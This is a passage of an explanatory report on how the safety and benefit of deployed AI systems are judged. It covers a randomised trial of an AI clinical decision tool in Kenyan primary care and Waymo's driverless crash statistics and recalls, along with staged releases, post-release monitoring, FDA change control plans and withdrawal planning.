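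If the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. The physicians rated 78 of the 115 concerns as minor. If only the 37 major ones count as harmful, the chance of finding none rises to 8%. A team should agree on what counts as harmful, with examples, before it compares two such reviews.

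Penda redesigned the tool, which had answered only when a clinician asked, in January 2025. The new version checks every record in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers came mainly from Penda and from OpenAI, which supplied the model, GPT-4o, so a more independent trial was a sensible next step.

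Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because an officer who used the tool for one patient would remember its advice when treating the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

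| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant.

An independent board reviewed safety during the trial, including once after the first 1,000 patients. The trial had no rule for stopping early for benefit, so these reviews did not make it more likely to find a benefit by chance. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

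### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw odds ratio is 1.08, slightly against the tool, while the adjusted one favours it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers.

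A made-up example shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,500 (2.9%) | 30 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where more treatments fail. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. A few busy officers with unusual failure rates could have had a similar effect. The adjusted figure is better because it came from the trial's main analysis and compares like with like more closely. But a result that changes direction after adjustment calls for caution. Future trials could avoid much of the problem by balancing officers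 within each clinic.

### What 196 treatment failures could show

The precision of the odds ratio depends mainly on the number of failures, and there were only 196 among 9,347 patients. Applying the interval to a failure rate of 2.0% gives a range of about 1.1% to 2.2%. The tool might therefore prevent almost half of treatment failures or none of them.

The failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, which matches the rate Agweyu and colleagues had planned for, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. The larger problem was that they had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, while an odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall to about 1.55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller fall, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients, with the same allowance for clustering. For hospital admissions and deaths, simulations suggested that a trial would need more than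 100,000. The sponsors and researchers decided not to extend the trial.

The trial may also have understated the tool's benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Many officers had probably used the earlier version. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool learned to avoid red signals, and the share of visits that initially triggered one fell from 45% to 35%. Officers who learned such habits before the trial could have kept them without the tool.

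### Better notes without better outcomes

Reviewers of 2,000 visits in the trial rated the notes clearly better when officers had the tool. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The difference in the notes was real, but for several reasons it doesn't establish that patients did better.

The software let officers copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the model's own writing. A better plan in the notes helps only if it changes what the officer and the patient do, and the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or the treatment of high blood pressure. Most primary care patients also recover within two weeks even if the officer makes a mistake. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that reviewers found a diagnostic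 error in about a third of visits without the tool, yet only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure.

Suppose every treatment failure came from a diagnostic error, and the tool prevented 16% of the errors and 16% of the failures. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.68%, and a trial would need about 83,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. The inconclusive result for treatment failures is therefore compatible with the improvement in the notes. A clinic could reasonably keep using the tool, which costs about four cents per patient, but it shouldn't tell patients that the tool makes them more likely to recover.

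### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

A company can't randomise a city's drivers, so comparisons of driverless cars use records from outside the company. Waymo publishes its own comparison on its Safety Impact page. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
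|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Anyone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Based on these figures, the system had about three crashes in the most serious category, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the true number could be anywhere from about one to nine, so the reduction is large even at the top of that range.

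The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The comparison also depends on whether the figures are for crashes or crashed vehicles. When two cars collide, police count one crash, but the cars' owners would count one each. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet should compare itself with the second figure, because it counts its own vehicles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.9 is for crashes, so it sets too strict a limit for a fleet that counts every crash involving one of its cars.

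### An outside check

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), and anyone can download the data. The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024.

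Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The IIHS researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

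Both studies find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use very different human crash rates for San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain the smaller gap in Phoenix, where the rates are 1.95 and 1.33. In San Francisco, much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where it drives and IIHS used the whole urban area. Against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's cars still had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 90% in Waymo's own analysis.

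The IIHS study is not fully independent, because its mileage and crash descriptions come from Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can do a similar study of them. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), this leaves no common yardstick for safety claims.

### Criticisms and replies

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that such braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, and that its own largest reductions are in other types, such as crashes at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. It also cites a study conducted with the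 insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

These are good replies to the claim about braking, but they don't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Teoh and colleagues treat both comparisons as legitimate. Comparing Waymo with the average driver is the right way to estimate how a city's crashes would change if Waymo replaced typical driving, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful professional needs a comparison with careful professionals.

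Empty cars are another source of bias. Of the 64 crashed Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could be injured. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that the cars need to drive a billion miles before anyone knows their effect on deaths. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles and publishes no separate figure for deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit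 by another vehicle. Even if that were the only death in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

Koopman also argues, according to Infobae, that company dashboards can play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. A crash rate leaves out a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it. Cities should ask for separate counts of such events.

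### Widening the release

Every new city, clinic or group of users is a distribution shift, even if the system stays the same. Some evidence transfers and some doesn't:

| Evidence from the old setting | When it transfers | What to repeat in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks and limits on what the system may do | The hardware, software and permissions are the same | A check of the installed configuration |
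| Skill in common situations | The new inputs resemble the old ones | A silent run, with extra cases of whatever is new |
| Calibration and alert thresholds | Seldom | An audit on local labelled cases |
| Benefit over the comparator | Local people and their alternatives are similar | A comparison with local drivers or usual care |
| Reviewers' ability to keep up | Seldom | A count of the cases that local staff can handle |

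Testing at a new site can reveal errors that testing elsewhere would miss. In the Kenyan record review, the tool treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although slightly lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It also interpreted FGC, the local clinicians' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

A system's crash rate usually carries over to a new city better than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% below the human rate. Human drivers in Los Angeles have 2.49 per million miles, so a 90% reduction there would mean a rate of 0.25. Waymo's actual rate there is 0.86, much closer to its San Francisco rate. The reduction in San Francisco was so large partly because Waymo's human benchmark there is so high.

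Gathering enough evidence in a new city also takes time. If human drivers there have the Los Angeles injury rate and the driverless cars keep Waymo's average of 0.67 per million miles, the company would need about 3.1 million miles to have a better than 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. To show the same for serious injuries, at the Los Angeles human rate of 0.15 per million miles, it would need to drive 20 million miles without causing one. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles driven there. They would have had none about 15% of the time, so the Atlanta figure is weak evidence by itself.

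Expanding to a new kind of road requires more caution than expanding to more streets of a familiar kind. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't support a claim about them. The company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle construction sites. Returning to the narrower service was the right response, and a release plan should specify in advance what will trigger such a return.

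The team should change one thing at a time where it can. While it widens the release, it should keep a randomly chosen group on the old version so that it can distinguish faults in the new version from problems that would have occurred anyway. Each step also has to last long enough for the team to detect the faults it is looking for. Suppose an agent receives a million requests a day and a new version harms the user in one request in 10,000. If 1% of requests go to the new version, the team can expect one harmed user a day, and has a 95% chance of at least one within three days. A full release would harm about 100 users on the first day.

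Those three days are enough only if people notice the harm at once. If it takes two weeks to appear, as some treatment failures do, the system will have harmed about 14 people at the 1% step before anyone notices the first case. After a full release, it would have harmed about 1,400. The team should therefore hold each step for at least the usual delay between an action and its outcome, plus the time needed to collect enough cases.

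## Keeping the evidence valid after release

The evidence from each stage describes one version of a system under the conditions in which it was tested. After release, the conditions change and developers update the software. A team therefore has to keep checking whether its old evidence still applies, so that it can catch a fault before many people are harmed.

### What to monitor and how soon each signal arrives

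| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Seconds | A broken data feed, a new scanner, older patients | Familiar inputs that now mean something else |
| Confidence, and the share of cases flagged | Seconds | More unfamiliar or ambiguous cases | Confident mistakes |
| Overrides | Seconds to hours | Disagreement between staff and the system | Errors that staff accept |
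| Near misses | Hours to days | Dangerous behaviour that happened to do no harm | Events that nobody selects for review |
| Confirmed outcomes | Days to months | Whether the system was right | Faults that arose since the latest outcomes |

No single signal is enough, and the more thorough hospital teams combine several. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that monitored a model for blood cultures by tracking its accuracy, the share of positive cultures, contamination rates and the mix of patients. Another team traced differences in an imaging tool's false alarms to the make of scanner.

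Input monitoring is quick and takes little work because it needs no labels, but it can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients a week for the risk of a serious infection. It correctly gives 200 of them a 30% risk and the other 800 a 5% risk. Then a resistant strain arrives and raises the true risk in the first group to 45%. The patients look the same as before, so the inputs and the confidence scores don't change, but infections rise from 100 a week to 130.

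Even a team with outcome data could miss the problem by watching the wrong measure. Here the AUC rises from 0.72 to 0.78 because the high-risk group now stands out more, even though the model understates that group's risk by 15 points. One study reviewed by El Arab and colleagues found that calibration could get worse while the model's ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable. Another found important changes in the inputs with no obvious drop in overall performance. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to collect labels, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system still works.

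### How long it takes to notice that harm has doubled

Suppose a system has long harmed 1% of the people it serves, and the rate rises to 2%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a team needs

n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. This gives about 980 labelled cases, in which the team would expect about 10 harms at the old rate and 20 at the new one. The formula treats the old rate as known. If the team has to estimate it from a sample too, it needs about 2,300 cases from each period.

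The time this takes depends on the size of the service and on how long outcomes take to appear. Here they take 30 days:

| | Small clinic | Large online service |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 40 | 100,000 |
| Share the team labels | All | 1% |
| Days to accumulate 980 labelled cases | 25 | 1 |
| Days until the last outcome is known | 55 | 31 |
| Extra people harmed by then | 22 | 31,000 |

The large service collects enough cases in a day, so labelling more would hardly help. It needs an earlier signal, such as complaints or near misses. If the clinic could label only a tenth of its cases, collecting 980 labelled cases would take about eight months, so it should pool its results with other clinics that use the same version. If either team checks its results every week, it also needs the limits for repeated tests, or it will raise too many false alarms.

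### When the system changes its own labels

As the Toronto team warned, alerts that lead to treatment can make a correct model look wrong, and retraining on the resulting records can make it worse. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating, and treatment after its alerts cuts that to 20%. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%, and if the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop. Without early treatment, the patients' risk returns to 40%. El Arab and colleagues cite a study showing that monitoring that accounts for this feedback can avoid harmful retraining.

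The most direct remedy is to decide a small, random sample of cases without the system. The model still scores these cases, but nobody sees the scores. If 40% of the high-risk patients in this sample deteriorate, compared with 20% of those whose doctors receive alerts, the model is still calibrated and the alerts are working.

Checking a model by withholding alerts at random can take a long time. Measuring a 40% risk to within 10 percentage points requires about 92 high-risk patients whose alerts were withheld. If the model flags one patient in ten and the hospital withholds alerts for 5% of patients, it needs 18,400 admissions, or more than four and a half years on a ward with 4,000 a year. It's also hard to justify withholding alerts that probably save lives. A hospital could instead withhold them only for a random sample of patients just above the alert threshold, where the benefit is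 least certain, though this would check the model's calibration only in that range.

Random audits are useful because people usually investigate only the cases a system flags. Suppose a fraud detector flags 200 of 10,000 payments, and investigators confirm 120 as fraud. If they never look at the other 9,800, the detector seems to miss nothing. Suppose they then audit 500 of those at random and find five frauds. That implies about 98 frauds among all 9,800, so the detector catches about 55% of fraud. Because the audit found only five frauds, the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 79%.

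### Waymo and stopped school buses

In August 2025, a month after its cars passed 100 million miles, Waymo released software that made some of them drive past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the fault. The cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

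This fault arose from the interaction between an old feature and a new prediction method, so the earlier miles were not evidence against it. Crash rates would not have revealed it either, because no car hit anyone.

Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on September 22, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Outside the company, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a news report about a car in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and cameras mounted on school buses in Austin recorded violations (Education Week, 2026). Such cameras are especially useful because they work even when the car's software fails to recognise the bus.

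Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17, eight weeks after the first event. The fleet would have driven roughly 16 million miles in that time. The recall report says the fix passed validation but gives no test results or pass criterion. Waymo said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

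The school district in Austin reported five more incidents in November. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that can't explain later incidents. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another violation on March 25.

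The January incident shows why testers should check whether a fix prevents the harmful event as well as whether it corrects the known cause. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations, the last on November 14, because it includes only those the company had linked to this software behaviour. CBS News reported that the district had counted 20 by December 1. Even with a correct software fix, a child would still be at risk if a remote worker gave the wrong answer, so the test has to include the remote workers.

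Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its cars illegally pass stopped buses, because the company has not published how many they encounter. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks for that number for every vehicle. It also asks for the exact software version in each incident, how Waymo learned of it, and the tests and criteria Waymo used. Any operator would benefit from keeping these records from the start. With them, an operator could use the rule of three to set a target for a fix. For example, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars pass at most one stopped bus in 1,000.

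In its November 2026 reply to NHTSA's second inquiry, Waymo said it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

The district had asked Waymo in November 2025 to stop operating while children were boarding and leaving buses, and says that Waymo refused. Without published rates of how often Waymo's vehicles and human drivers pass buses, a temporary restriction for a few hours a day was the safer choice. Waymo could argue that its passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass buses. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

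### Waymo and freeway construction zones

The second fault was probably older. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

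These 13 events happened on only three days, and cars that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake. They are therefore much less informative than 13 independent failures, and a month without an event may only mean that the cars met few difficult closures. Routing the rest of the fleet away from a location as soon as one car enters a closed lane there could prevent some of these repeated mistakes.

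After the May events, Waymo stopped freeway service again. It began installing new software on June 16 and returned to freeways from June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars near them. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help. The recall report again contains no test results for these changes.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's regulator banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work, including around emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi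 rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

A return to supervised operation is the right response to a second failure of this kind. Before driverless service resumes, the regulator could require the supervised driving to include a minimum number of different closures, some of which don't appear on any map, because thousands of miles of open freeway would provide little evidence about this fault.

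### Which updates cancel earlier evidence

After an update, the team should work out which earlier results the change could have altered. It can start by running both versions on the same stored cases and counting how often their outputs differ. If they differ in 0.2% of cases, and the output in one case doesn't affect any other, the new version's harm rate across the stored cases can exceed the old one's by at most 0.2 percentage points. Reviewers can then concentrate on the cases where the outputs differ. This limit doesn't apply to a self-driving car or an agent, because one different action can change everything that follows.

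| Change | Minimum retesting before wider release |
|---|---|
| Faster code or new logging, with identical outputs | Replay |
| A different display of the same score | Supervised use, because people may respond differently |
| New sensor, database, file format or laboratory test | Replay and a new shadow run |
| Retrained model that advises a person | Replay and a new shadow run |
| Retrained model that acts by itself | Replay, simulation, a shadow run and supervised operation |
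| New tool, higher spending limit, higher speed or new type of road | Supervised operation with tight limits |
| New instructions for remote staff or reviewers | Supervised trials that include those staff |

The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much of the earlier evidence remains valid. Waymo's August release changed predictions about other road users but not the bus feature, yet it invalidated the evidence for how the two worked together. Developers should list every component that uses the output of the part they changed and test those combinations in closed loop. An agent's supplier may also replace the underlying language model. The team should treat the replacement as a retrained model, even if the team's own code stays the same.

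Retraining a model for one site can also make it worse at others. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a second review by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), reports this warning about radiology models adjusted to one hospital. A team that shares one model across several sites has to repeat the tests at each one.

### Change plans agreed with the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on some updates in advance through predetermined change control plans. It reviews each plan as part of the application to market the device. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

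A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the update, including the criteria the new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. If a change falls outside the plan or fails to meet the criteria, the company can't use the plan to release it.

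For example, the maker of a tool that reads chest scans could plan to retrain it for a new scanner and require at least 90% sensitivity on a fixed set of scans that the developers never see. The plan could not cover turning the tool into a treatment adviser. Each update must pass this stage gate, and setting the criteria in advance prevents the company from choosing them after seeing the results. The agreed tests can still miss an unexpected side effect, as might have happened with Waymo's August release, so a good plan also covers monitoring after each update and a way to restore the previous version.

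### How often hospitals monitor and withdraw systems

Published evidence of monitoring in routine care is scarce. The second review by El Arab and colleagues, which covers 25 earlier reviews, cites a count of 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI. Only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinical setting. Three dealt with monitoring for fairness between groups of patients, and one of those described a method in clinical use.

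The same count also found very little formal guidance on which measures to use or how large a change should trigger a response. Of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after release. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) found a similar gap in a different set of 46 frameworks, of which about a third addressed how oversight should adapt over time.

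Several reviews recommend plans for returning a system to an earlier version, suspending it or retiring it. But El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 empirical studies and found little direct evidence of how hospitals do this. These findings are based on publications, so they don't show what share of hospitals have a threshold or a withdrawal plan. Some hospitals may monitor their systems well without publishing anything, and the studies come mostly from rich countries and radiology.

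A hospital can test its plan for withdrawing a system by practising it. The plan should name the result that triggers withdrawal, the person who can order it at any hour, and what staff will do without the system. Staff who have relied on alerts for two years may have lost the habit of looking for problems themselves. To check, the hospital can switch the system off for a planned shift, with extra staff on duty, and see whether they still notice the patients it would have flagged.
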